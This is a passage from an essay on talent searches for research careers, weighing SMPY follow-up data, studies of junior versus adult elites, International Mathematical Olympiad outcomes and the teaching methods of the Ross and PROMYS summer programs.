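Parents are an obvious rival explanation, since an adult who arranges an exam for a twelve-year-old probably helps in other ways too. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that about 30 percent of the top 1 in 10,000 had a parent born abroad, rising to 41 percent among those who had already done especially well by their mid-thirties. Immigrant parents may have pushed their children harder, or may have been unusually able themselves. A comparison with siblings, or with equally able classmates who never took the test,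 would help to separate these explanations, but the main follow-ups compared participants with the general population and other high achievers.

Some evidence suggests that eager parents did not inflate the hit rate by much. Lubinski and colleagues collected doctorate rates from three studies of people in the top 1 percent. Among men, 27 percent earned doctorates in Terman's study, 30 percent in Project Talent, which tested high school students across the country in 1960, and 28 percent in SMPY's first two cohorts. The Project Talent students took the tests in their ordinary schools, so their parents did not need to seek out a talent search. The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different generations and doctorates became more common over the century.

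Learning the result might also change a child. Nature (2016) quotes Dona Matthews, a developmental psychologist, who argues that calling children "gifted" or "ungifted" can undermine their motivation to learn. If she is right, the label held some SMPY children back. But a letter from Johns Hopkins could just as easily have made a bored seventh grader more ambitious. SMPY also offered many participants faster courses, whose effects are discussed later. The hit rates in these studies therefore describe children who took the test, learned their scores and often received extra teaching. A recruiter who copied only the test might get somewhat different results.

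SMPY's recent work does not settle these questions. Lubinski (2026) lists a 2025 paper by Gabriella Noreen, Lubinski and Benbow on what participants, as adults, think of their education, and another by Lubinski on fairness in educational selection. The first won its journal's Paper of the Year award in August 2026, according to the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Participants' opinions can suggest which experiences mattered, but not how the same people would have fared without them. In *Study Updates*, Benbow and Lubinski (2026) told the two oldest cohorts to expect their next survey, which should provide new outcome data, in January 2027. By then, the first cohort will be in its late sixties and most careers will be nearly complete.

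### How the balance of scores predicted the field

The level of a child's scores helped to predict how much she would achieve, and the gap between her mathematics and verbal scores helped to predict her field. In both the SMPY and Duke groups, people who later wrote books or published in the humanities tended at 13 to be stronger in verbal reasoning than in mathematics, while those who later published in science and engineering tended to be stronger in mathematics. Lawyers in the SMPY group fell in between. The 21 people who took graduate degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics before they were 13, so even at that age the SAT was becoming too easy to measure the strongest of them.

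Nearly all of these people had the ability to do something else. In the SMPY group, 94 percent were in the top 1 percent even on their weaker score, so a future novelist among them could typically have handled the mathematics in an engineering degree. Makel and colleagues conclude that even profoundly gifted people "primarily do what they are best at." Interests also tend to match strengths. People with a verbal tilt tend to prefer subjects about people and living things, while those with a mathematical tilt more often prefer physical objects and abstract systems.

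Suppose two twelve-year-olds both score 700 in mathematics, but one scores 480 on the verbal section and the other scores 720. The first is more likely to become a physicist, despite her lower total, because mathematics is clearly her strength. The second has more good alternatives to mathematics, such as law, history or journalism. A recruiter who wants mathematicians should look at the gap between a child's mathematics and verbal scores as well as the mathematics score itself, while one who also wants people to write policy might want both children.

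These are differences between group averages, and there can be many individual exceptions. They help explain why so many people found by a search named for mathematical precocity ended up outside mathematics. Of the 320 people in the SMPY group, only 90 had a graduate degree in mathematics, computing, engineering or the physical sciences.

### Women's and men's careers

SMPY's men and women earned similar numbers of degrees, but their careers diverged. In the 2014 study, the median income in the first cohort was $140,000 for men and $80,000 for women. Part of the gap arose because more of the men worked full time (89 percent, compared with 69 percent of the women). Among full-time workers, the medians were $150,000 for men and $101,000 for women. Men were more likely to be chief executives or to work in computing, science and engineering. Women were more likely to be schoolteachers, to work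 in health care below the level of a doctor, or to be homemakers. Similar proportions of men and women worked in finance, medicine and law.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell attribute much of this to what people wanted. Men said they had spent an average of 51 hours a week on their careers over the previous 15 years, and women 40. Thirty percent of women and 7 percent of men said they would work less than 40 hours a week in their ideal job. On average, men put more weight on high earnings, full-time work and making an impact, and women on part-time work, community and time for close relationships. Both sexes named family far more often than work when asked what made life worth living, and they were equally satisfied with their lives. The researchers see these as different ways to build a good life, only some of which lead to the top of a profession.

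SMPY's researchers also point to differences in abilities and interests among the top 1 in 10,000, where the girls had wider interests and more evenly balanced mathematics and verbal scores than the boys. By about age 50, 28 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women had published in a technical field, but the women were three times as likely as the men to have published in biology or medicine.

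Gelman complained that this part of the 2014 paper reported the differences between men and women without the averages. Men scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than women on agreement that society should invest in their ideas because those ideas were more important than other people's, but readers don't learn whether most men agreed or hardly any did. A gap of that size is also modest, since a man picked at random would score higher than a woman picked at random about 58 percent of the time.

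A bigger problem is that SMPY asked people about their preferences after they had lived with their choices for decades. A woman may have cut her hours in 1990 because her employer offered no leave and her husband earned more. At 50 she may sincerely say that she values part-time work, but her answer doesn't show what she would have chosen at 25 with better options. SMPY's researchers accept that bias has also affected women's careers and note that women still do more of the work at home.

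The doctorate rates show how much opportunity can matter. Among women, 4 percent of those in Terman's study and 5 percent of those in Project Talent earned doctorates, compared with 24 percent in SMPY's first two cohorts, while the men's rate barely changed. The ability of women in the top 1 percent did not increase fivefold between 1960 and the 1970s, and their interests probably would not have changed that much unless universities and employers had also changed what they allowed.

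Sex differences in achievement among SMPY's graduate students are harder to explain by ability and interests, because the men and women were alike in both when they began their doctorates. By 50, nearly equal shares had published in a technical field (76 percent of men and 73 percent of women), but the men had published an average of 27 articles each and the women 14. The women reported working 44 hours a week on their careers over the previous 15 years, compared with 50 for the men. This 12 percent difference in hours seems too small to explain why the women published about half as many articles, although a few very prolific men could have raised the men's average, and more women than men had left full-time work. Family duties, discrimination and free choice could all have contributed, but the survey can't separate their effects.

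Benbow expected some change. According to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, she said it would be interesting to see whether the differences continued in later generations, and that universities were already more welcoming to women in mathematical fields. Lubinski's publication list includes a paper in preparation on how parenthood affects men's and women's incomes in these cohorts. It may help explain the income gap, since a gap that opens mainly when people have children would rule out some explanations.

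### Recruiting at 13 or at 23

The most useful comparison for a recruiter is between people SMPY chose as children for their test scores and people it chose as adults because they were already training as scientists. It chose the adults in 1992, when they were in the first or second year of a doctorate. Men outnumbered women by more than three to one in many of their programs, so SMPY invited all the women and an equal number of randomly selected men. In 2003 and 2004, it surveyed 586 of these adults, whose average age was then 35, and 380 people chosen as children from the top 1 in 10,000, whose average age was nearly 34. More than 80 percent of each group replied.

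Lubinski and colleagues found the talent-search group and the graduate students about equally successful. The shares with tenured or tenure-track posts at the 50 leading American universities did not differ significantly. Just over half of the talent-search group had doctorates, compared with nearly four-fifths of the graduate students, but the talent-search group included almost everyone who earned $250,000 or more. In the talent-search group, 43 percent had a medical degree, earned at least $100,000 or held a tenured or tenure-track post at a top-50 university, compared with 30 percent of the graduate students.

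Remarkably, one exam before the age of 13 could predict later achievement about as well as admission to a leading doctoral program. But the combined measure favors the children because it counts medical careers and high incomes, which they were freer to pursue. Few people studying for a physics doctorate at 24 will become physicians, and science is not the best-paid career open to them.

SMPY surveyed both groups again in 2017 and 2018 and found them equal in some respects but not others. As before, the first figure is for men and the second for women. A "senior position" means tenure at a research-intensive university or a job that experts judged comparable, such as an executive post at a Fortune 500 company or a senior government job.

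| Reached by about age 50 | Found by the SAT at 12 | Found in graduate school at about 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior position | 20% / 20% | 20% / 18% |
| Tenure at a top-25 university | 5% / 8% | 6% / 3% |
| Refereed article in a technical field | 28% / 8% | 76% / 73% |
| Patent | 19% / 6% | 39% / 30% |
| National Science Foundation grant | 8% / 4% | 20% / 14% |

The children found by the talent search and the graduate students were equally likely to reach a senior position of some kind, but the graduate students were much more likely to have done technical research. To get 30 people who would eventually publish in a technical field, a recruiter would have needed about 107 of the boys or 40 of the men in graduate school. The difference between the girls and the women in graduate school was much greater.

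Publishing an article is a low standard for someone who began a science doctorate, since most students must do publishable research to finish. The children compare better at the highest level, where they were about as likely as the graduate students to have tenure at a top-25 university, and the women were more likely. But a professor of law or history counts toward that figure as much as a professor of physics. National Science Foundation grants are a closer measure of what a technical recruiter wants, and the male graduate students were more than twice as likely to have won one.

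The graduate students had achieved all this with lower test scores, and SMPY's researchers put their ability nearer to the top 1 in 200 than the top 1 in 10,000. By 25, they had chosen a science and done well in it for years, and professors who knew the field had picked them from many applicants. That information made up for a large difference in measured ability. Only three of them had appeared in SMPY's top group as children, so a recruiter who relied on the highest scores at 12 would have missed nearly all the rest.

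Based on hit rates, a recruiter who wants technical researchers should favor graduate school. Waiting also avoids spending ten years keeping in touch with children who will become surgeons and executives. The case for starting at 13 depends on whether an early program can change the path a child takes, which these studies did not measure. A boy who becomes a corporate lawyer counts as a miss in the calculation above, but a recruiter might say that a good camp could have turned him toward research. A graduate student has an adviser, a thesis topic and several years of specialized training, and may be harder to redirect. If so, early recruitment could be worthwhile despite its lower hit rate. That argument depends on premise 4, and SMPY's follow-ups can't support it, because SMPY recorded the careers its participants chose without trying to steer them toward a particular problem.

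## How many leading adults an early search misses

Lewis Terman's critics often cite William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who by most accounts took his test as California schoolboys and scored too low to join his study. Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor, and Alvarez won the 1968 prize for work on subatomic particles. None of the 1,528 children in the study is known to have won a Nobel Prize.

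The story is a fair warning about coverage (premise 2), but it is weak evidence, because two successful adults are far too few to measure coverage. Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a very good test would probably have selected no future laureates. Suppose that one child in a million goes on to win a science Nobel, and that children above Terman's cutoff had 100 times the usual chance. Terman could then have expected 0.15 laureates among his 1,528 children, so the most likely number was zero.

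### Junior and senior champions

The largest collection of such evidence is *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached the top internationally in sport, science, chess, music and other fields. They concluded that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are mostly different people, often nearly 90 percent so, and that the very best adults had made slower early progress than the adults just below them. Top early performance, they wrote, "is not a sensible selection criterion" for programs that want to develop world-class adults. If they are right, Stanley's talent search is a poor model for such programs.

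Their best data come from sport, where teenagers and adults compete in equivalent championships. The junior championships had a hit rate of 18 percent, the share of junior internationals who later competed internationally as seniors. Coverage was 28 percent, the share of senior internationals who had competed internationally as juniors.

Güllich and colleagues combine the two rates into a single overlap, which is the share of all the people in either group who belong to both. With H for the hit rate and C for the coverage, their formula is:

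overlap = H ÷ (1 + H × (1 − C) ÷ C)

With a hit rate of 18 percent, 1,000 junior internationals would produce 180 senior internationals. Those 180 make up 28 percent of the seniors, so there would be about 643 seniors, 463 of whom had never been junior internationals. The junior and senior groups together would contain 1,463 people, and the overlap of 180 is 12.3 percent of that total. The review gives 13 percent, probably because the calculation started from unrounded figures.

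"Nearly 90 percent different" is therefore accurate, but it sounds worse than either of the rates behind it because the overlap can never be higher than the hit rate or the coverage, and is usually lower than both. A search that got half its choices right and found half of all future champions would be very successful, yet the two groups would be 67 percent different by this formula.

A recruiter learns more from the separate rates. Coverage of 28 percent means that a sport that accepted only junior internationals would lose 72 percent of its best adults.

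The share of leading adults missed also depends on how success is defined. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten are also nearly 90 percent different people. But a prodigy who becomes the world's eleventh-best player is a failure under this calculation, and most recruiters would be satisfied with the eleventh-best researcher in their field.

### How a 49-fold advantage leaves most champions outside

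Güllich and colleagues report that in seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Even so, more than 70 percent of senior internationals came from outside the junior elite.

Both statements can be true because the junior elite is tiny. Suppose a country has 100,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 are junior internationals, and 18 percent of these become senior internationals. The other 99,000 have odds 49 times lower, which gives them a success rate of about 0.44 percent. The junior elite then produces 180 senior internationals and everyone else about 440, or 71 percent of the total.

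In a post that appears on the blog aggregator Bubbles, Alex Dimakis says the review's emphasis on early stars and leading adults being mostly different people is a base-rate fallacy, because it neglects how many more ordinary candidates there are. He notes that the review acknowledges the early stars' advantage, but its practical advice gives that advantage little weight. A coach in the invented country who gave 1,000 training places to the junior internationals would be training 180 future champions. If the places went to other young athletes at random, the coach would be training about four.

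The coach could do better only with another way to recognize the 440. Güllich and colleagues suggest looking for young people with above-average but not top results who have also practiced seriously in other disciplines. They don't report what share of people chosen this way reach the top as adults, and a great many teenagers fit the description.

Evidence from sport may also overstate how many people an early search in mathematics would miss. *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs*, a meta-analysis, gives three reasons why top young athletes often fall back. Many reached puberty early, were among the oldest in their age group, or had practiced their sport far more than their rivals. These advantages shrink or even reverse by adulthood. Early puberty doesn't help with algebra, but a twelve-year-old who is eleven months older than a classmate, or whose parents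 taught her algebra, may well score higher on the SAT for that reason. Both advantages should matter less at 17, which is a reason to expect a later search to miss fewer people.

### What "99 percent different" measures

The most dramatic figure in the review by Güllich and colleagues is that the top 1 percent in cognitive ability at age 12 and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-thirties are 99 percent different people. A reader could easily conclude that childhood tests are worthless.

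However, the figure could not have been lower than 80 percent. Among 1,000 people, ten are in the top 1 percent for ability and 50 are in the top 5 percent for earnings. Even if all ten of the most able children became top earners, only ten of the 50 people in at least one group would be in both, an overlap of 20 percent. If ability were unrelated to earnings, an average of 0.5 people would be in both groups, and the overlap would be about 0.8 percent. The table shows cases in between.

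| Share of the ablest 1% who become top earners | Share of top earners who had been in the ablest 1% | How "different" the two groups are |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (chance) | 1% | 99% |
| 15% | 3% | 97% |
| 25% | 5% | 96% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

Most people would call a test impressive if a high score made a child five times as likely as average to become a top earner, but such a test would lower the review's measure only from 99 percent to 96.

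The published overlap of 1 percent is still close to chance, but it is hard to tell from this how much childhood ability affects earnings. The formula assumes that the hit rate and the coverage describe the same population, but the hit rate came from 2,329 members of SMPY and the coverage from a dataset of 3.9 million people. Salary in the mid-thirties is also a poor measure of success for this group. Many of the most able SMPY members spent their twenties earning doctorates, and a junior professor of mathematics doesn't count as a top earner.

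Another comparison in the review shows how a percentage of this kind can hide a large advantage. Graduates of elite American universities, about 5 percent of the population, were 85 percent different from the top 5 percent of earners in their late twenties. If both groups are exactly 5 percent of the population, about 26 percent of the elite graduates were top earners, roughly five times the share expected by chance. Some of that advantage may come from the university rather than from the students it chose.

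A search that selects the top 1 percent can catch at most a fifth of any group five times the size of the one it selects, however good the test is. Recruiters for a field that needs many people should not expect to find most of them through a search this narrow, at any age.

### Laureates who started slowly

The review's second main finding challenges talent searches more directly. Güllich and colleagues compared how often other scientists cited 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 1,595 nominees who never won, over the 28 years before the prize or nomination. In the early years, the laureates were cited less often than the nominees.

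"Early" here means early in a scientific career. A physicist who won the prize at 60 would enter this comparison at 32, long after any talent search. The finding doesn't show what laureates were like at 12, and most may have been far ahead of their classmates.

A comparison in Germany, which starts a little younger, covers 45 German Nobel laureates and 307 winners of the country's highest national science award who had not won a Nobel Prize. The laureates were less likely to have won a scholarship as students and took longer to get their first full professorship. Their early progress was modestly slower on average, by 0.41 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen laureate would have started more slowly than a randomly chosen winner of the national award about 61 percent of the time. This suggests that judges of university students and young professors missed some of the best scientists,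 so recruiters who wait until people are 20 or 30 will miss some too.

In the chess data, players who had ranked in the world's top three as adults were 62 rating points weaker at 14 than players who had peaked between fourth and tenth. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 59 percent in a long match. However, the comparison involved only 15 players in the first group and nine in the second, and all of them were extraordinary children.

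One of the review's examples of an unremarkable start is Viswanathan Anand, a former world chess champion. A reader commenting at The Common Reader, a literary blog, objected that Anand had played for India's adult team at 15, won the national adult championship at 16 and become a grandmaster at 18. Anand was a late bloomer only compared with the greatest prodigies. A search that took the best chess player in each large city would have found him easily.

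### Whether selection reversed the relationship

Within a week of publication, critics argued that the negative relationship between early and adult performance came from how the researchers chose whom to study. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, asked whether they were "conditioning on a collider" and observed that short players seem to do well in professional basketball. A collider is something that two other things both affect. Conditioning on it means looking only at people who have it, which can create a relationship between its two causes.

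Allen Downey, in *Jumping to Conclusions*, uses volleyball to explain the problem, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but a competitive volleyball player usually needs at least one of them. So the shorter players tend to be the better jumpers, even though being short doesn't help anyone jump.

The researcher Michel Nivard applied the same reasoning to the review. Nivard writes that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association" (quoted in *Selektions bias*, 2025, on the Danish blog Punditokraterne).

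Whether this happens depends on how people enter the elite group. Suppose that early and adult performance have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, and that both follow a bell curve. There are two ways to choose the top 1 percent:

- If we choose people only for their adult performance, the correlation among them shrinks to about 0.18. It shrinks because everyone left has nearly the same adult performance, but it stays positive.
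- If we choose people for the sum of their early and adult performance, the correlation among them becomes about −0.55. Someone with a weak start can only enter this group by becoming an exceptional adult, while a child star can enter with a less impressive adult career.

So the objection is strong if Güllich and colleagues chose people on a mixture of early and late performance, and much weaker if they chose them on adult performance alone. Anonymous users on the forum Hacker News disagreed about which method was used. One pointed out that the review's filter seemed to apply only to adults. Another replied that the researchers had pooled people who were elite as children, as adults or both.

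The first user was closer to the truth. The overlap figures do combine people from both ages, but they are not correlations. The negative relationship comes from comparing laureates with nominees, the top three chess players with the next seven, and world-class athletes with national-class ones. Each comparison starts with groups defined by adult success and then looks back. One of the critics at The Common Reader recommended a similar design as a remedy.

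However, early performance could have affected who entered the adult groups. A scientist with an outstanding early record might be nominated partly for reputation, while one with a modest early record would need a major discovery. A sports federation might keep funding a former junior star whose results had become ordinary, but would have no reason to keep funding an athlete with similar results who had never been a star. The groups just below the top would then contain too many early stars, making the very best look like slow starters by comparison.

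*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, supports this suspicion. It uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can make a helpful early advantage look useless or even harmful among elite adults. The size of the distortion depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap between laureates and nominees is due to this distortion.

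Selecting people for adult success can also make two causes of that success appear to trade off against each other when they don't. Suppose that early talent and wide experience both help a scientist. Among those who reach the top, the ones with less early talent will tend to have more experience, because otherwise they would not have got there. A slow start and wide interests would then go together among laureates even if neither led to the other. This is a problem for the paper's advice that young people should practice about two disciplines besides their own.

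Güllich and colleagues had answered two related objections in the review itself: restriction of range, which shrinks a correlation among people who are all very good, and regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one. They argued that neither could explain a negative relationship at the top, or why some kinds of practice predict more success among juniors but less among world-class adults. They are right about restriction of range, which in the example cut the correlation from 0.5 to 0.18 without making it negative. But their argument doesn't cover selection on a mixture of early and late performance, which is what concerned their critics.

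Brooke Macnamara, a psychologist at Purdue University, and David Hambrick of Michigan State University, who both worked on the study, discussed it in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best in the world*, published in March 2026. Macnamara described top adult performers as "late bloomers," and Hambrick recalled being surprised by the value of training in several disciplines. Neither addressed the selection problem there. Edson Filho, a sport psychologist at Boston University who had no part in the study, found the results intriguing but pointed out that gymnasts peak much younger than most athletes and that the analysis left out money and coaching.

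The dispute gives recruiters no reason to prefer slower children. The negative relationship, if real, holds among people who have already come close to a Nobel Prize or a world title. Both sides agree that among twelve-year-olds, stronger early performers are more likely to succeed.

The review may be more useful on when to make students specialize. One of its proposed explanations is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them. If so, a program that persuades a fifteen-year-old to commit to AI safety may keep her from discovering that she would be a better biologist. The review suggests that a physics program for gifted students should encourage them to study computer science, ecology or philosophy as well. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it is easy to act on, since a camp can recruit at 15 without asking for a decision until much later.

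### Olympiad contestants as adults

Researchers can avoid most of these selection problems by following a whole group of people forward from youth. Agarwal and Gaule (*Invisible Geniuses*, 2020) did this with all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, counting each person's final appearance. They searched for these people in databases of mathematics doctorates and publications up to 2015, then identified those who had won a Fields Medal or been invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which mathematicians consider an honor.

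Each olympiad problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42, and the average was 16. After allowing for country and year, each additional point went with:

- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate
- 2.6 percent more publications in mathematics and 4.3 percent more citations
- a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of speaking at the International Congress
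- a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of a Fields Medal.

A contestant who solved one more problem completely was therefore about 7 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, against an average of 22 percent for all contestants. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones. As with SAT scores in SMPY, differences within an already exceptional group still predicted later outcomes, and there is no sign here that the slower starters did better.

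The hit rate depends greatly on what counts as a hit. Just over one in five contestants earned a mathematics doctorate, 1 percent spoke at the International Congress, and 0.2 percent, or about nine people, won a Fields Medal. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that a gold medalist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. With so few Fields medalists, two or three different committee decisions could have changed that ratio considerably, but the advantage is too large to dismiss.

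The share of mathematicians who won olympiad medals as teenagers varies widely with the group counted. Agarwal and Gaule counted about 89,000 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. Of the olympiad medalists in their sample, 665 had such a doctorate, which is less than 1 percent of that total. Yet about half of the people who won Fields Medals from 1990 to 2018 had been olympiad medalists. Part of the reason is that the Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, which favors people who start early. Olympiad medalists might make up a smaller share of the winners of a prize for the best work of a lifetime.

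This contrast is the strongest evidence for premise 2, but it supports only a narrow version of the premise. If progress on AI safety depends on a few people with the mathematical ability of a Fields medalist, a recruiter who meets olympiad medalists at 17 or 18 will meet a large share of those people. If the field needs hundreds of competent researchers, olympiad medalists can supply only a tiny fraction, and the recruiter should look mainly in universities. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that some people may excel at research without scoring well in such contests or enjoying them, and that others may become interested in mathematics only after their teens.

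### Equal scores, unequal careers

About half of the contestants came from low- and middle-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule compared them with contestants from rich countries who competed in the same year and got the same score. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. They also published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations. The same gaps were smaller for contestants from middle-income countries.

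The 34 percent figure is slightly too high. In a statistical model of the logarithm of publications, the coefficient for low-income countries was −0.337, which Agarwal and Gaule read directly as a percentage. This common shortcut works well only for small coefficients, and an exact conversion gives about 29 percent. The figure for citations would shrink more, but both gaps would still be large.

The study discusses several possible explanations. Contestants from poor countries may care less about mathematics and more about winning a place at a good university. They may also have trained harder for the olympiad, in which case the same score would reflect less ability, although rich countries generally have better training camps and materials. Or they may have had the same ability and interest but worse universities, less money and more pressure to earn a living quickly. The study can't separate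 these causes, but medalists from poorer countries were no more likely than others to hold academic jobs outside mathematics or visible jobs in industry, so they had not simply moved to other careers that were easy to find online.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that contestants as a group would have produced 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations if those from low- and middle-income countries had published as much as those from rich countries. This assumes that the entire gap is avoidable. The estimate would be too high if some of the gap came from different interests, or if new mathematicians from poor countries took university posts that others would have filled.

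The search had already found these contestants, who had reached a world final by the age of 19, but many still did not become mathematicians. A recruiter who wants to help them should concentrate on the years just after the olympiad, when a scholarship or an invitation to apply to a leading university could make a difference. Agarwal and Gaule recommend both. Another camp at 14 would do little for a student who later can't afford to study mathematics.

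Other children never reach the olympiad. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medalists. Only 10 percent of contestants in 2018 were female. Waiting until 17 doesn't help find children who dropped out of the competition years earlier or never heard of it. To find them, a search has to start earlier and reach ordinary schools, as the universal screening in Florida did.

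## How Ross, PROMYS and the Research Science Institute teach

Ross and PROMYS give teenagers six weeks of number theory problems. Undergraduate counselors, many of them former students, help without giving away the answers. The Research Science Institute (RSI) places each student with a working scientist for a four-week project. Both designs are simple, but copying Ross requires counselors who already know the method, and copying RSI requires dozens of scientists willing to give up part of their summer.

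### Arnold Ross's demonstration class

Arnold Ross had learned mathematics by discovery himself. As a teenager in Odessa in the early 1920s, he studied in a small group under Samuil Shatunovsky, a university mathematician. Later, at the University of Chicago, he admired E. H. Moore's Socratic teaching. Ross became head of mathematics at Notre Dame in 1946 and within a year started a summer course to show high school teachers how to teach this way. According to Shapiro, it grew to more than 200 teachers with funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

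In 1957, Ross taught a class of teenagers in front of the teachers who had doubted them, which demonstrated a teaching method as well as the teenagers' ability. One student, who became a mathematics professor, remembered "a dozen Jewish boys in the middle, surrounded by nuns." Teaching a dozen bright volunteers couldn't show how an ordinary class would do, which was presumably what the teachers wanted to know. But Ross enjoyed it, and within a few years teaching such students had become the program's main purpose.

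### Six weeks of number theory

Both camps concentrate on number theory, the study of whole numbers. The Ross Program's *Math at Ross* explains that many of the subject's ideas are easy to notice but lead to much deeper ones. Students begin with familiar topics such as common divisors and remainders. By the end, according to the program's *Mathematical Topics*, they reach quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers have square roots when only remainders count.

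Ross and PROMYS leave most of the day unscheduled. Ross requires about three hours of class a day, part of it in small groups led by a counselor. PROMYS has a lecture from 9:00 to 10:30 each weekday morning. Students spend much of the remaining time on problem sets, alone or together. *A Wonderful Math Program for High School Students* reports that in 2011 and 2012, PROMYS staff handed out a problem set each weekday and collected it the next.

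*The Demise of the Young Scholars Program* (Jackson, 1998) reports that Ross's lectures lagged behind the problem sets, so students had explored an idea for themselves before a lecturer discussed it. In most courses the lecturer explains a method before students practice it, so an imitator could easily get Ross's order wrong.

The lectures also seem to matter less than the problems. One of Ross's early doctoral students told Shapiro that Ross was a terrible teacher who never kept to the topic. His lectures rambled more in the 1990s, when he was around 90, but the camp still did well, and the students treated the gaps and errors as extra problems to fix.

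Each Ross problem set has four kinds of problem, which Ross Program's *Problem Sets* lists as:

- terminology, where students work out what the important words mean
- numerical problems, where they calculate examples
- exploration, where they look for patterns and suggest general rules
- "prove or disprove and salvage if possible," or podasip, where they decide whether a statement is true and repair it if it is false.

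Students give their work to a counselor, who comments on it and may ask for a revision. Neither camp gives grades.

Good problem sets take a lot of work to write, because an idea that appears in one set has to return in later ones. In 2001 two former Ross counselors, Anna Medvedovsky and Noah Snyder, traced each line of ideas through the old sets and rearranged the problems to slow the early weeks and speed up the later ones. A new organizer can start from existing problems, since Jackson printed a sample of Ross's and Ohio State University has a long series of more advanced sets in the same format on its website.

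### Repairing a false statement

One podasip in Jackson's sample is about arithmetic "modulo m," where we replace every result by its remainder after division by m. Modulo 8, for example, 3 × 5 is 7, because 15 leaves a remainder of 7. The statement is that a polynomial of degree n never has more than n roots modulo m. (The degree is the highest power of x, and a root is a value of x that makes the polynomial equal zero.)

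The statement looks safe because it is true in ordinary arithmetic, where a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. A student might test it on x² − 1 by trying every possible x for several values of m:

| m | Roots of x² − 1 modulo m |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 4 |
| 7 | 1, 6 |
| 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 9 | 1, 8 |
| 15 | 1, 4, 11, 14 |

The statement is false, since x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots modulo 8. The student has to salvage it. She might guess from the table that it holds when m is an odd prime or a power of an odd prime, such as 9. But x² has three roots modulo 9, since the squares of 0, 3 and 6 are all multiples of 9. The natural next guess is that m has to be prime.

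To prove this, it helps to see what went wrong modulo 8. We can write x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1). When x is 3, the factors are 2 and 4. Neither is zero, but their product is 8, which counts as zero. This can't happen modulo a prime, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The proof builds up from lower degrees to higher ones:

1. A polynomial of degree 0 is a constant other than zero, so it has no roots.
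2. Assume that the claim is true for degree n − 1, and take any polynomial f of degree n. If f has no roots, there is nothing to prove.
3. If f has a root r, dividing f by x − r leaves no remainder. So f(x) = (x − r)g(x), where g has degree n − 1.
4. If s is a different root of f, then (s − r)g(s) is zero. Since s − r is not zero and m is prime, g(s) must be zero.
5. Every root of f except r is therefore a root of g, which has at most n − 1 roots. So f has at most n.

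A careful student will also ask whether the statement holds for any other m. If m is not prime, it equals a × b, where a and b are both smaller than m. The polynomial ax then has degree 1 but at least two roots, 0 and b. So the corrected theorem is that, for m greater than 1, every polynomial of degree n has at most n roots modulo m exactly when m is prime.

The student may already have had a counterexample in her notes. Another problem in Jackson's sample is to count the square roots of −1 modulo ten different numbers, the last of which is 65. There are four modulo 65 (8, 18, 47 and 57), so x² + 1 has four roots. Glenn Stevens, who runs PROMYS, tells students that the numerical problems are the most important ones because the results give them something to explain.

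### Counselors who were once students

Shapiro, then a co-director of Ross, told Jackson that the "real reason" for the program's success was the counselors, who lived in the dormitory with the students. This is an insider's opinion, but the staffing at Ross and PROMYS is consistent with it. According to Ross Program's *Counselors*, each Ross counselor looks after a "family" of about four to six students, marking their work, leading discussions, encouraging them and keeping them safe. Each PROMYS counselor has three or four students and lives on their floor, close by when possible.

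Counselors are fairly cheap. Ross pays each one $6,500 plus room and board for the six weeks, according to the Ross Program's *Working as a Ross Counselor*. The salary comes to roughly $1,100 to $1,600 per student. Ross prefers graduate students in mathematics or undergraduates who have finished at least two years, and expects them to have taken abstract algebra.

It is harder to find people who can hold back from giving answers. PROMYS tells its counselors not to give answers, according to Rico Serfaty's *A Journey of Questions*. When a student brings Stevens a question, he replies with more questions, so that students who solve a problem know they did it themselves. AI models can now write proofs for such problems, so the rule works only if students choose not to get answers from the models.

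According to B.U. Bridge (2003), PROMYS is often where newcomers first get stuck on a mathematics problem or live alongside students who have achieved more. Older students, who went through the same thing a year or two earlier, can reassure them.

Each summer PROMYS has about 60 first-year students, 20 returning students and 25 counselors. If counselors served for two summers on average, the camp would need only 12 or 13 new ones a year, about a fifth of a first-year class. Some alumni stay much longer. Shapiro came to Ross as a student in 1966, worked there as a counselor for three summers and became director in 2000. Li-Mei Lim, the executive director of PROMYS, also started there as a student and returned as a counselor during college.

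### How the design spread, and what happened in Chicago

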